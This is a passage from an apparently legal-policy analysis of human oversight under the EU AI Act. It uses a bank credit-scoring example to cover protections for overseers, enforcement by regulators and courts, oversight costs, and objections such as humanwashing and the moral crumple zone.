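Fixed-term contracts create a similar gap. Even the EDPS's new rules define dismissal as ending a DPO's term before it expires. An EU institution that dislikes its DPO's advice can therefore wait for the term to end and decline to reappoint the DPO. The three-year minimum term limits this tactic but doesn't prevent it.

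Discrimination law suggests a better approach. In *Jiménez Melgar* (2001), an employer didn't renew a Spanish worker's fixed-term contract while she was pregnant. The CJEU held that letting a contract expire wasn't a dismissal, so the ban on dismissing pregnant workers didn't apply, but that refusing to renew it because of her pregnancy would be unlawful discrimination. Similarly, a ban on dismissing overseers wouldn't cover an expired contract, but a ban on all adverse treatment should. The overseer would still need to know why the bank didn't renew her contract, and employers often don't have to give reasons when a contract expires.

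The bank could deal with these problems by replacing point 10 of its mandate with five more exact promises.

- The bank will not treat you worse because you used these powers in good faith. This covers dismissal, removal from the role, pay, appraisals, promotion and shifts, and any refusal to renew your contract.
- If you ask, the bank will give you written reasons for any such decision within ten working days. If the facts suggest a link with your overrides, pauses or warnings, the bank has to prove that there was none.
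- Only the board's risk committee may approve your dismissal or removal from the role, or a refusal to renew your contract. It will hear you first.
- The bank may take you off live cases at once if it has evidence of careless decisions. The head of internal audit must approve this, and your pay and post stay as they are.
- These promises apply to employees, contractors and agency staff, and continue for a year after you leave the role.

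The bank should put the promises in each overseer's contract. If they are only in a staff policy, it may be able to withdraw them before dismissing someone.

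## How regulators and courts could enforce an overseer's authority

A bank that had made no such promises would be bound only by the AI Act and any other applicable law. Suppose it is March 2028, Article 26 is in force, and the bank still has its original two overseers and no mandate. The head of lending countersigns every override, usually a day after the refusal letter goes out. One of the overseers thinks this breaches Article 26(2), because she can't change a decision before it reaches the applicant.

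### How a case starts

The overseer's simplest option is to complain to the market surveillance authority. Anyone with grounds to suspect a breach of the Act may do so, according to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 85*. The complainant needs no personal stake, as the law firm Steptoe notes in *EU AI Act Decoded*, so a refused applicant, a trade union or a rival bank could complain too.

The authority has to take the complaint "into account", but Article 85 gives the complainant no right to an investigation or a decision. Under the GDPR, by contrast, a data protection authority must investigate a complaint as far as appropriate, and a complainant who hears nothing for three months can take the authority to court.

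The bank might also trigger a case itself by reporting a serious incident. Article 26(5), as reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires it to report one immediately, first to the provider and then to the importer or distributor and the authorities. Serious incidents include breaches of EU law that protects fundamental rights, so discriminatory refusals could count, but a late countersignature would not. The report would therefore describe the refusals, and the authority would have to ask why nobody had reversed them.

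The authority can also inspect the bank on its own initiative.

### Who investigates, and with what powers

For credit scoring, the market surveillance authority is normally the national financial supervisor. It already knows how a bank it supervises works and who reports to whom, though it has traditionally been concerned mainly with whether banks can pay their debts.

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, handles some cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the Digital Omnibus, gives it sole responsibility for most systems built on a general-purpose AI model when the system and the model come from the same company or group. This responsibility covers the deployer only if the deployer also belongs to that group. A technology company that screened job applicants with its own model would answer to the AI Office, but the bank would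 not.

National authorities get their basic powers from the EU's general market surveillance regulation. They can demand documents and data, enter business premises and inspect without warning. In this case, the inspector would want the software's permission settings, the time each letter went out, and the head of lending's messages to the overseers.

The inspector would also want to talk to the overseers without their manager in the room. The Digital Omnibus expressly lets AI Office officials question staff during an inspection. The general regulation's list of minimum powers doesn't include interviews, so the financial supervisor's power to do the same depends on national law.

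### What the authority has to prove

To establish a breach of Article 26(2), the regulator must show how much authority the overseers needed and that they had less. The bank will defend the countersignature as a sensible second check and cite its freedom to organise its own resources. The overseer can't avoid this dispute by claiming a right of her own, because Article 26 doesn't give her one.

The authority's best argument is that the software sends refusal letters before the head of lending has signed them. Article 14(4)(d) includes the power to disregard an output, and nobody can disregard a refusal that the applicant has already read. The case would be much weaker if the software held each letter until the head of lending had signed it.

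The bank could also argue that it had no way of knowing what the duty required, since EU law requires penalties to have a clear and foreseeable basis. This defence might fail, because courts generally expect a bank to take legal advice on a vague duty, but it gives a cautious regulator a reason to start with an order instead of a fine.

Other breaches are far easier to prove than an overseer's lack of authority. The provider's manual requires a person to check every refusal, and inspectors could tell from the logs whether anyone opened the file. A regulator with few inspectors will probably build its case on missed checks and mention the overseers' lack of authority second, if at all.

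A regulator can also act without settling the argument about "necessary" authority. Under Springlex's *Article 82 Compliant AI systems which present a risk* (2024), a copy of the official text, it can demand measures when a system complies with the Act but still endangers health, safety or fundamental rights. The regulator would have to evaluate the system and consult the public body that protects the rights concerned. It could then require the bank to remove the risk of unfair refusals, but the bank might do so by adjusting the software without giving its overseers any more authority.

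### What the authority can impose

Legislators designed the Act's remedies largely for faulty products. If an authority finds that a risky system breaks the rules, it can order corrective action within at most 15 working days, and can restrict or withdraw the system if no corrective action follows. Withdrawing the credit-scoring software over one bank's staffing would punish every other bank that uses it. Ordering that bank to stop countersigning overrides would fit the problem better.

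The authority can also seek a fine. *Article 99* (2024) of the AI Act limits fines for breaching deployers' duties under Article 26 to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the lower of the two applies. The Digital Omnibus extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", companies that have recently outgrown the definition of a medium-sized one. Fines for EU institutions are limited to €750,000, according to the law firm CMS.

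| Deployer | Annual turnover | Highest possible fine under Article 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Large bank | €2 billion | €60 million |
| Mid-sized bank | €300 million | €15 million |
| Small mid-cap lender | €120 million | €3.6 million |
| Small lender | €20 million | €600,000 |
| EU institution | Not relevant | €750,000 |

These are maximums, and actual fines may be a small fraction of them. The GDPR's maximum for breaking the rules on data protection officers (DPOs) is at least €10 million, yet Toyota Bank Polska was fined about €60,000 over its DPO's position. In some countries a court imposes the fine instead of the authority, and each member state decides how far public bodies can be fined. A public job centre might therefore face no fine for an arrangement that could cost a bank millions.

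Giving the authority false, incomplete or misleading answers is a separate breach. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties*, a consolidated copy of the Act's enforcement rules, lists the maximum fine as €7.5 million or 1% of turnover, with the same lower limits for smaller companies. A bank that filled in its override register just before an inspection would risk this fine.

The AI Office can take a more flexible route by accepting a company's promises, making them legally binding, and reopening the case if the company breaks them. A promise to let overseers' decisions take effect without a countersignature would suit this procedure well, because the AI Office could check compliance against specific wording. The AI Office can also impose daily payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover until the company obeys.

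None of these powers would get the overseer her job back if the bank dismissed her for complaining.

### Are there authorities to complain to?

Member states had to designate their authorities by 2 August 2025. *Who Oversees AI in the EU?* reports that most were behind schedule a week before the deadline. The European Commission's list of national contact points had only eight entries in March 2026 (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). By 17 June, nine member states had designated both the market surveillance authority and the notifying authority that the Act requires, and 12 had legislative proposals pending, according to the non-profit Future of Life Institute (2026).

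The two counts show that about two-thirds of member states were most of a year late, but they measure different things, so they don't show that progress was as slow as one country in three months. In September, *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* (Cabas Arráiz, 2026) still described governments as actively setting up their enforcement structures. The Commission can start infringement proceedings against a state that designates no authority, according to *Market Surveillance Authorities under AI Act* (European Commission).

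A designated authority may still have nobody who can assess human oversight. The Act requires authorities to have adequate staff, with expertise in fundamental rights as well as technology, and governments must report to the Commission on their authorities' resources every two years. The second reports are due in August 2027 and will be the last scheduled check on staffing before Article 26 starts to apply to credit scoring four months later.

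The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which enforces the Act within the EU's own institutions, is further along. Its head told a European Parliament working group that the EDPS had set up a separate AI unit, with staff from other departments and new recruits, and had mapped which institutions use potentially high-risk systems (Wiewiórowski, 2026, *Governance and Enforcement structure of the AI Act*). He gave no headcount and left open whether the EDPS had the people and technology to run a proper "sandbox", a supervised environment for testing AI systems.

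Wiewiórowski also stressed that data protection authorities keep all their existing powers over AI systems that process personal data. Until December 2027, the bank's overseer would therefore do better to complain to the data protection authority that the bank's refusals are automated decisions with no real human review. The Dutch authority fined Uber on that basis in August 2026.

### Evidence that overseers have authority

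A regulator can't directly observe that an overseer lacks authority, so it has to infer this from records and tests. Each kind of evidence has a weakness that a determined bank could exploit.

| Evidence | What it shows | How a bank could game it |
|---|---|---|
| Written mandate | What overseers may do without asking | Sign it and ignore it, or write it after the inspector calls |
| System permissions | Whether an overseer can change a result alone | Leave the button on and let a manager undo its effect later |
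| Override register | When each override took effect and who reversed it | Have overseers raise doubts orally, so that nothing enters the register |
| Share of overrides later reversed | Whether overrides last | Discourage all but the obvious ones, which nobody needs to reverse |
| Stop drill | Whether the pause works and who restarts the system | Announce the date and hold it on a quiet Sunday |
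| Planted errors | Whether overseers catch and correct wrong results | Plant obvious errors, or warn the team |

The permission settings are the best place to start, because software usually records when someone changed them. If the bank gave its overseers the right to reverse refusals three days after the authority's first letter, they lacked that right when the letter arrived. The register is more informative, but the bank can more easily keep cases out of it. If it shows 50 overrides a month and only one of them reversed, the bank looks respectable, but an overseer may explain that the team wanted to make another hundred.

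Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) contrast checklists with live tests of overseers in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*. They suggest using a checklist first and testing overseers where it gives no clear answer. Tests need experts in human behaviour, who are expensive, and nobody has settled how often to repeat them after a software update or a change of staff. Some failures are also hard to score, because people disagree about what a fair decision would have been.

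Langer and colleagues also warn that, without concrete standards, an organisation can defend almost any arrangement afterwards as the best one possible. The obvious answer is to make the bank commit itself beforehand, through a dated mandate and a published staffing calculation, so that an inspector can check whether the bank did what it said it would.

An overseer who misses a planted error and one who sees it but is afraid to act produce the same result, so planted errors alone don't show whether overseers lack skill or authority. Two tests could help distinguish these. The overseers first review 50 applications with planted errors in a session that no manager can see, with the usual number of minutes for each. The bank later slips 50 comparable errors into their ordinary work.

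Suppose they correct 40 errors in the private session but only 15 at their desks. The ten they missed in private point to poor training or too little time. They could probably have recognised the other 25 but let them stand. Pressure from management could explain this, but so could people concentrating harder when they know it's a test. The authority would therefore still need interviews and messages to support its case.

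The bank has a reason to avoid such tests, since bad results would be evidence against it. The Act gives authorities powers to examine an AI system but none that clearly lets them test the deployer's staff. An authority could encourage voluntary testing by announcing reduced fines for banks that find and fix problems.

Equality bodies could use the evidence too, but they may not get all of it. The amended Article 77 lets them go through the market surveillance authority to obtain information created or maintained under the Act. That includes the bank's logs but might not include its override register, because the Act doesn't require one.

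### The missing standard and guidance

A technical standard could turn some of this evidence into fixed requirements. Langer and colleagues reported in 2025 that the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC were drafting one, alongside an international standard on human oversight, ISO/IEC 42105. Standards were still late when the EU's amending regulation postponed the high-risk rules in July 2026.

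A high-risk system that follows a finished harmonised European standard is legally presumed to meet the requirements of Articles 8 to 15, which include the provider's duties on oversight. The software company could therefore rely on such a standard for its override button. The authority of the person who presses the button falls under Article 26, which the presumption doesn't cover, so the bank couldn't rely on the standard for that.

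The Commission's guidelines matter more for deployers. They must now cover Article 26, and member states must take them into account in their rules on penalties. The Digital Omnibus sets no deadline for the guidance on Article 26, although it requires guidelines on how the Act fits with product legislation by 1 August 2027. Wiewiórowski said in March 2026 that the Commission and the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) were also preparing joint guidelines on how the Act fits with the GDPR.

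One paragraph on authority in the guidelines would be enough to help the inspector in the March 2028 case. It could say that an override must take effect before the decision reaches the person concerned and must not require approval from the manager who wants the output. Guidelines don't bind courts, but a bank that had ignored such a paragraph could hardly claim that the duty was unclear.

### What happened after the DPO investigation

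The 2023 investigation of data protection officers (DPOs) shows how authorities enforce similar duties. *2023 Coordinated Enforcement Action* (2024) reports that ten of the participating authorities had already enforced the rules on DPOs. Many of the cases concerned organisations that had no DPO or hadn't registered one. France ordered 22 municipalities to appoint a DPO. Ireland identified 77 public bodies that might be breaking the rules and issued one decision. Slovenia found that about 520 public bodies hadn't told the authority who their DPO was, but all of them then supplied the details and none was fined.

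Cases about independence and resources were much rarer. Belgium stands out, with eight decisions between April 2020 and August 2023. Two were about conflicts of interest, two about reporting to top management, and one each about independence, support, involvement and failure to appoint a DPO. Estonia closed an investigation into a DPO's independence with a warning.

The report mentions cases about data protection officers' resources or support in only three countries. Belgium issued one decision, the Czech authority found that the foreign ministry had broken the rules, and Denmark looked into several municipalities and saw no need to act. The list isn't complete, but three is a small number given how many officers have no budget and little time.

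The Dutch authority had never issued a decision solely about a DPO's position. It had usually treated the matter as an aggravating circumstance, or come across it while investigating something else. Regulators could easily treat an overseer's lack of authority the same way, adding a paragraph about it to a decision on discriminatory refusals.

As a result of the investigation, Croatia started 417 enforcement actions, Hungary opened 29 inquiries into public bodies, Greece was investigating 31 public bodies, and Sweden was investigating all 48 organisations it had contacted. The EDPB expected some of these to end in orders or fines but could not yet report any outcomes in January 2024. Austria, Croatia and Poland, which all took part, have since fined organisations over their DPOs' conflicts of interest, but it is unclear whether those fines resulted from the 2023 investigation.

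The same pattern would be bad for overseers. Inspectors would quickly find a bank that had assigned no overseers if they looked, but they would seldom examine whether assigned overseers could do anything. They also couldn't use Slovenia's shortcut, because deployers don't have to register their overseers.

### Going to court instead

The AI Act leaves people's existing legal remedies in place, as *Recital 170* confirms. An overseer could also try to base a claim on Article 26(2), even though it gives her no express right. The Court of Justice of the EU has sometimes allowed private claims under rules that don't mention them. In *Muñoz* (2002), it let a fruit trader sue a competitor over EU quality standards for grapes. In *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), it held that car buyers must be able to claim compensation for illegal emissions software, because the rules on approving cars also protected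 individual buyers.

This reasoning fits the loan applicant better than the overseer, because human oversight exists to protect people affected by the system, and the overseer's authority is a means to that end. The overseer would have a stronger claim under her employment contract, especially if it contained the bank's promises.

A court might still have to interpret "authority" in an employment case. *Leistritz* and *X-FAB Dresden* both began when a DPO lost the post and sued. If the bank dismissed an overseer for overriding too often, she could argue that the Act required the bank to give her that power and that using it was her job.

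Applicants have more options:

- Article 86 of the AI Act will give them a right to an explanation of the system's role in the decision, which Punzi and colleagues connect to the deployer's ability to oversee the system. The answer might reveal that nobody could have changed the result.
- The GDPR lets them claim compensation for damage caused by an unlawful automated decision.
- Discrimination law can make the bank justify a pattern of refusals once an applicant has shown facts that suggest discrimination.
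- The EU's new consumer credit directive, which member states had to apply from 20 November 2026, lets consumers demand human intervention when a lender assesses their creditworthiness automatically. They can ask for a review of the decision, and a review by someone who can't change it would hardly deserve the name.

Few people will sue over a refused loan, so a consumer organisation may be a more realistic claimant. Since July 2026, the AI Act has been on the list of laws that such organisations can enforce through collective actions. Once Article 26 applies too, an organisation could ask a court to stop the bank's practice without proving that any customer lost money or that the bank was negligent. This looks like the most promising private route for bank customers, but it probably wouldn't help job applicants, because they aren't acting as consumers.

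Liability law offers less help with enforcement. The Commission withdrew its proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025 (Bauer, 2026, *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*). Member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt new product liability rules, which make it easier to prove that a complex product was defective. Those rules could help a patient injured by a faulty diagnostic system. But they don't cover being denied a loan, and they target manufacturers rather than a bank that gave its overseers too little power.

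### Contractual penalties until the rules apply

Bauer argues that until late 2027 only contracts can settle whether human oversight is real. A customer can't see whether a firm's experts could still catch the AI's mistakes. But a firm that has kept such experts can prove its confidence by promising to pay a large sum if the work fails, which would be too expensive for a firm without them.

The sum has to be larger than the loss, because customers can't always prove a failure. If a job is worth *v* and the customer can prove a failure with probability θ, the promised payment *L* must satisfy

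L ≥ v / θ

If a job is worth €100,000 and the chance of proof is 50%, the firm has to promise to pay at least €200,000. The firm must have that much money, and a court must be willing to enforce a payment of twice the loss. The chance of proof falls if the customer checks the work with the same AI model that produced it, since the model may make the same mistake again. If the chance falls to 40%, the minimum payment rises to €250,000.

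The model's weak point is its reliance on courts. Since *Cavendish* (2015), English courts have enforced payments above the actual loss if they are in proportion to a legitimate interest of the customer. Bauer thinks that preserving human oversight could be such an interest but knows of no court that has said so. The model is also circular, because courts will recognise the interest only if customers are already paying for genuine oversight, which customers will do only if courts enforce the promise.

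The model shows only that this trap is possible. Its numbers come from calibration rather than data on real contracts, and its author runs a compliance firm, an interest the paper discloses. In the model, the trap never costs more than drafting contracts that avoid it, so the simpler contract looks like the better choice. The parties can tie the price to the quality of the oversight. If the bank hired an outside firm to review its refusals, the fee could fall by 20% in any month in which the reviewers caught fewer than 80% of planted errors, without anyone having to prove that a particular refusal was wrong.

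The larger problem is who can enforce the contract. The bank may be happy with reviewers who confirm its refusals, in which case it won't insist on the discount, and the applicant isn't a party to the contract. A penalty for bad results might also lead the outside firm to push its reviewers to override more often, which would be another kind of pressure.

If the bank owed the penalty to the overseer, someone with a reason to claim it would at least have the right to do so. Her contract could promise her six months' pay, on top of any other compensation, if a court found that the bank had punished her for an override. National law may limit the amount, but she wouldn't have to prove her losses. The bank could add this clause today, though banks inclined to punish overseers are the least likely to offer it.

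## Routes to stronger rules, their costs and the objections

An employer that wants to punish its overseers won't adopt rules that prevent it from doing so, so stronger rules must also come from outside the employer. Unions, national parliaments and the EU could each provide them, but most of these routes leave out some overseers or address only part of the problem.

| Route | Who could benefit | What it could change | Main limit |
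|---|---|---|---|
| Employer's contracts and internal rules | Its own overseers, including contractors | Everything in the bank's mandate | Voluntary |
| Collective agreement | Employees of one company or sector | Job protection, workload, use of override data | Both sides have to agree |
| National employment law | Employees in one country | Dismissal, burden of proof, appraisals | Can't safely redefine oversight |
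| EU law on algorithmic management | Overseers of software that manages workers | Power to override, possibly job protection | Leaves out credit scoring and medical devices |
| Amendment to Article 26 | Overseers of all high-risk systems | All of the above | Legislators left the article alone in 2026 |

### What employers and unions can do now

A willing employer can act fastest. The bank could also make its mandate harder to withdraw by asking the software company to copy parts of it into the instructions for use. If those instructions include a rule that overrides need no countersignature, Article 26(1) arguably requires the bank to follow it. The bank could still ask for new instructions later, but the request would leave a record that an inspector could find.

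A collective agreement is more durable, because the bank can't rewrite it alone. German works councils have a particular advantage, since an employer needs their consent, or a ruling from an arbitration panel, before it introduces technology that can monitor employees' performance. An override register with names and times can do that, so the council could consent only in return for a promise that managers will never use the register to rank overseers.

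The timing of consultation also matters. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that workers have no real influence if they hear about a system only shortly before it is installed. They cite an OECD experiment in three German firms, where consulting workers improved job quality and preserved the productivity gains. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show whether the bank's overseers would catch more errors.

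Unions represent staff, not loan applicants. A works council might resist planted errors because they test its members, even though the tests protect customers.

### Does Article 2(11) cover overseers?

Article 2(11) of the AI Act lets the EU and member states keep or introduce laws that better protect workers' rights when employers use AI systems. It also allows collective agreements that do this. The Commission made the same point about laws in a March 2026 reply to the European Parliament, according to Agence Europe's *Algorithmic management at work* (2026).

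This provision typically protects employees whom software monitors or ranks, but it seems better to read it as also covering overseers. An overseer at a bank corrects software that scores applicants, so the bank could argue that a ban on dismissing her for an override has nothing to do with her rights as a worker. But the wording doesn't draw that distinction, and she risks dismissal for an override only because her employer uses the system.

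Even on the narrow reading, a national law against retaliation would probably be valid, because Article 26(3) leaves employment law in place. The reasoning in *Leistritz*, which let Germany go further than the GDPR in protecting data protection officers, should also allow a member state to make the bank prove why it dismissed an overseer.

A national law on overseers' authority would be riskier. A ban on requiring countersignatures for overrides, for example, would mainly protect applicants, and according to Recital 1, the Act prevents member states from restricting the use of AI systems unless it explicitly authorises them to. A member state can therefore regulate how the bank treats an overseer more safely than it can regulate her power over decisions. A minimum review time falls somewhere in between, because workload is a working condition but the rule would also limit how the bank uses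 its software.

Self-employed contractors are a further gap, since EU law doesn't normally treat them as workers.

### What Parliament asked for

In *Digitalisation, artificial intelligence and algorithmic management in the workplace*, a resolution of 17 December 2025, the European Parliament asks the Commission for a proposal on algorithmic management. The term covers software that monitors workers, or that makes or supports decisions about them. Parliament reports that the resolution passed by 451 votes to 45, with 153 abstentions.

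Its sixth recommendation is that overseers should have the competence, training and authority their functions require, "including the authority to override automated decisions". This would settle much of the argument about authority. If the bank's personnel department used software to assess staff, the people overseeing that software would benefit.

The overseers in the lending department would gain only as workers, because the software they oversee makes recommendations about customers. If the bank used software to rate them by speed or override rate, they could demand an explanation of the rating and a human review. In *Regulating AI at Work*, Adams-Prassl (2026) would go further and prohibit some forms of worker monitoring, but only in specific contexts and for certain purposes.

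The resolution is weaker on retaliation. It calls for protection for "workers exercising their rights", which more clearly covers an employee who challenges her own rating than an overseer who corrects someone else's. But it also calls for at least the level of protection in existing EU law, including the Platform Work Directive, which protects overseers. If the Commission followed that request, it would explicitly name overseers among those protected.

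The EU treaties need not prevent stronger rules. Laws on protection against dismissal normally need unanimity among the member states, but Parliament based its request on the EU's powers over working conditions and data protection, which are also the basis of the Platform Work Directive.

Parliament's support for a binding law is less clear. Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU lawmakers send mixed messages on new rules for AI*, reports that Parliament removed a call for a legislative initiative after opposition led by the centre-right European People's Party. But the adopted text requests a proposal under a treaty article that provides for directives, which are binding. Six days earlier, employers said in a *Joint statement on the European Parliament’s INL on AI at work* (2025) that they wanted Parliament to reject the recommendations entirely.

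### Where the Commission's plans stand

The Commission answered on 10 March 2026. It repeated its general commitment to respond to such requests with a legislative act, but made that subject to consultation with unions and employers and announced no specific measure. A parliamentary source called this "real doublespeak", Agence Europe reported.

Stronger rules would probably come through the Quality Jobs Act, a planned package on working conditions. Twelve trade unions and 22 employer organisations took part in the first consultation. The second ran from 20 July to 28 September 2026 and covered algorithmic management, health and safety, subcontracting, the digital and green transitions, and enforcement, according to the European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026).

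On 30 November, the proposal was still pending. Aloisi and De Stefano wrote that Roxana Mînzatu, the Commission's executive vice-president, hoped it would be adopted in early December. Aloisi and De Stefano want it to include independent human review and a duty to suspend harmful systems. DLA Piper's *The EU Quality Jobs Act* notes that the Commission hasn't confirmed whether it will propose one directive or several instruments. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) complains that many of the Commission's options aren't legislation.

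A directive would also be slow. The Platform Work Directive took five years from the Commission's proposal to the deadline for national laws, and most member states missed it. At that pace, a proposal made in December 2026 would take effect around the end of 2031, four years after Article 26 starts to apply to credit scoring.

Amending Article 26 could be much quicker, because a regulation needs no national laws to implement it. The Digital Omnibus took about eight months from proposal to entry into force, although it mostly relaxed or postponed duties, which is easier to agree on. Two added sentences would achieve most of what is needed: "Overseers must be able to override an output before it takes effect. Deployers must not subject them to adverse treatment for performing their functions."

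### What stronger oversight would cost

The bank's staffing costs can be estimated using assumed prices, which readers can replace with their own. An overseer costs her employer €65,000 a year, including social contributions and overheads, or about €42 per hour of casework. The bank already has two of the six overseers it needs and receives 104,000 applications a year.

The small firm is also invented. It has 40 employees and uses software to sort 600 job applications a year. The software recommends rejecting 480 of them. One employee spends ten minutes on each of those 480 and on each of 20 others, and a colleague can replace her.

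| Yearly cost | Bank | Small firm |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewing cases | €260,000 for four more overseers | €3,500 for 83 hours |
| Extra training | Included in salaries | €1,200 for two people |
| Independent checks of a sample | €8,000 | €1,500 |
| Legal advice and tests | €20,000 | €1,500 |
| Software changes and override register | €30,000 | Included in the product |
| Senior review of disputed overrides | €8,000 | Negligible |
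| **Total** | **€326,000** | **€7,700** |
| **Per application** | **€3.13** | **€12.83** |

Most of the bank's cost comes from the existing duty to check every refusal, not from new rights for overseers. Three of the four extra overseers are needed only for that duty. Without them, the total falls to €131,000, or €1.26 per application.

The software would also still save the bank money. If loan officers spent 15 minutes on every application, the bank would need 17 of them. Six overseers would cost €715,000 less. After the other items in the table are included, the saving is about €650,000, not counting the price of the software.

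The small firm is much worse off. Reading all 600 applications without software would take 100 hours and cost €4,200, so overseeing the software costs more than the work it replaces. Free training, checks and legal templates from the government would save the firm only €700 a year, and it would still do better to read the applications itself. For a firm with 6,000 applications, the same fixed costs would come to 70 cents per application instead of €7.

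BusinessEurope (2026), the European employers' federation, reports from a study it commissioned that companies perceive EU social legislation as most burdensome when it involves extensive reporting and documentation. In the bank example, simpler forms would save little because 80% of the cost is staff time, but they would help the small firm more.

### Uniform rules or scaled ones?

The cost to small firms is a good argument for scaling the rules. Parliament's resolution would adjust the burden to the employer's size and resources, the technology and the level of risk. But size is a poor guide to harm. A two-doctor clinic that misses a heart attack does much more damage than a large retailer that wrongly rejects someone for a Christmas job.

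Severe errors and widespread errors need different safeguards. A rule that multiplied severity by the number of people affected would treat an error that costs one person €500,000 the same as one that costs 10,000 people €50 each. The first error calls for careful study of that person's case, but even careful study of single cases could miss the second, so someone has to look for a pattern across cases.

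| Safeguard | When it should apply |
|---|---|
| Overrides take effect before the output does | Always |
| No retaliation for overrides made in good faith | Always |
| Longer review, or a second reviewer | When an error could do serious or irreversible harm |
| Regular random samples and published error rates | When the system affects many people |
| Separate oversight unit with its own budget | When the system affects many people and errors could be serious |

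The first two safeguards can be the same for employers of all sizes because they need few extra staff and no new reports. A small employer has even less excuse for punishing an overseer for disagreeing, since it usually knows exactly why she did.

The other three need thresholds, which companies may try to evade. A company could, for example, divide its applications among subsidiaries to stay below a numerical limit. Regulators would therefore have to count everyone the system affects across the whole corporate group.

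### Does oversight make bad systems look respectable?

Green argued in 2022 that human oversight policies legitimise flawed systems. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) quotes his warning that such policies let public agencies "adopt flawed algorithms" and "shirk accountability" for the resulting harm. An agency that couldn't defend a system's accuracy can still offer reassurance by pointing to the employee who checks its results. This takes little effort if the employee can't change any of them.

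So far, this objection applies to weak authority. An overseer who can hold back refusals makes a bad system expensive to run, and her overrides leave evidence of what is wrong with it. But Green also doubts that people can oversee algorithms well at all, and giving them more authority doesn't resolve that doubt.

The best reply to Green is to accept his condition. According to Sterz and colleagues, his work has prompted calls for evidence that people can oversee a system before anyone relies on them to do so. The bank could run its planted-error test before launch and keep the software switched off if the overseers caught too few of the errors. A regulator would have to approve the pass mark, because a bank eager to launch would set it low.

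Wilson and colleagues make a related charge about the phrase "human in the loop". Their term "humanwashing", modelled on greenwashing, describes using such language to put a system in the best possible light. In an engineering control loop, sensors send information to a controller, which sends instructions back to the machine, and a person can supervise the exchange. A loan decision doesn't feed back in this way. In everyday speech, being "in the loop" only means being kept informed, so a bank could truthfully use the phrase for overseers who receive copies of refusals they can't change.

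The criticism is mainly of empty claims. Wilson and colleagues see prospects for combining human and machine strengths, and urge readers to ask what effect the person has and what evidence there is for it. The bank could answer with its review times, override and reversal rates, and test results. They overstate one legal point, because the GDPR's general right of access to personal data applies whether or not a human took part in the decision.

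### Who takes the blame?

The researcher Madeleine Elish has warned of a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a highly automated system, the nearest human can take the blame even if they had little control, which protects the technology and the company behind it.

A fatal crash in Arizona in 2018 shows how this can happen. A self-driving Uber test car hit and killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. The safety driver, who was supposed to watch the road and take over, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, since investigators found that she had been looking at her phone, but the company had given her a monotonous job of the kind that people do badly.

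An overseer under the AI Act has some legal protection. The duties in Article 26 bind the deployer, so a regulator would fine the bank for breaching them, and a refused applicant would normally sue the bank too. Her employer could still discipline her or try to recover its losses from her. German courts limit what an employer can recover. An employee pays nothing for slight negligence, a share of the loss for ordinary negligence, and usually the full loss for gross negligence, though courts can reduce even that. Doctors are more exposed, because patients can sue them personally and professional bodies can discipline them.

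Sterz and colleagues argue that three of their conditions for effective oversight (power, knowledge and self-control) also make an overseer morally responsible, which gives a way to decide when blaming the overseer is fair. An overseer lacks the knowledge if given 63 seconds per application, and lacks the power if overrides take effect only after the refusal letter has gone out. In either case, most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the arrangement.

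This makes Elish's warning chiefly an objection to weak authority, but stronger authority also makes it fairer to blame the overseer. The bank should therefore promise to cover claims against her and her legal costs unless she acted deliberately or with gross negligence. Its records should also show how long she had for each case and what information was on her screen.

For some jobs, no amount of authority would make human oversight effective. If nobody can stay alert for hours while monitoring a self-driving car that almost never fails, naming an overseer mainly decides who gets blamed. The objection in that case is to human oversight itself.

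### Can overrides make an accurate system worse?

The hardest objection to answer is that human overseers can make decisions worse. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies, which found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. Combining people and AI reduced performance where the AI was better than the people and improved it elsewhere.

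Suppose the bank's system gets 40 of the day's 400 recommendations wrong and the overseers override 20 of the 400. If 15 of the overrides are right, errors fall to 30, but if only eight are right, errors rise to 44. When both kinds of error are equally bad, overrides help only if more than half are correct.

Stronger authority makes poor overseers more harmful. Where the software is reliably better than its overseers, this is also an objection to oversight itself, and software is improving faster than people are. The Vaccaro survey doesn't settle whether oversight is worthwhile for every deployer, because accuracy isn't the only aim. For example, a bank's overseer may accept a slightly higher default rate to stop the bank from treating a group of applicants unlawfully.

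A bank can also send overseers only the cases where they are likely to help. Sterz and colleagues describe a method in which the software produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. If the set has only one answer, that answer is used automatically. If it has several, a person picks from them. For certain tasks, this method gave more accurate results than letting people choose freely. It wouldn't suit the bank's refusals under the current manual.

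If independent samples keep showing that most overrides are wrong, the bank should retrain or replace its overseers, or ask the provider to change the manual. The bank should still let overseers pause the system, since software that is accurate on average can break.

### Would better systems, testing or appeals be cheaper?

Better software is the best of these alternatives. If the supplier halved the errors, every applicant would benefit and overseers would need no extra time. But testing before launch can't detect a data feed that fails months later, and the supplier still needs someone to notice the remaining errors.

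Handling appeals takes less time than checking every refusal. Suppose 12 of the bank's 120 daily refusals are wrong, and that 20% of the people wrongly refused appeal, as do 5% of the others. That makes about eight appeals a day, which take six hours at 45 minutes each and correct at most two or three errors. Checking all 120 refusals takes 30 hours and corrects six errors if the overseers catch half of them. Appeals take about half as much time per corrected error but leave nearly ten of the 12 applicants with a wrong refusal.

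Appeals favour people who know their rights and have time to use them. An appeal may be enough when mistakes are minor and easy to undo, but when they are serious, it should supplement a check beforehand. The possibility of relying on appeals is a real objection to universal oversight, but it doesn't justify weak authority, because whoever hears the appeal must be able to change the result.

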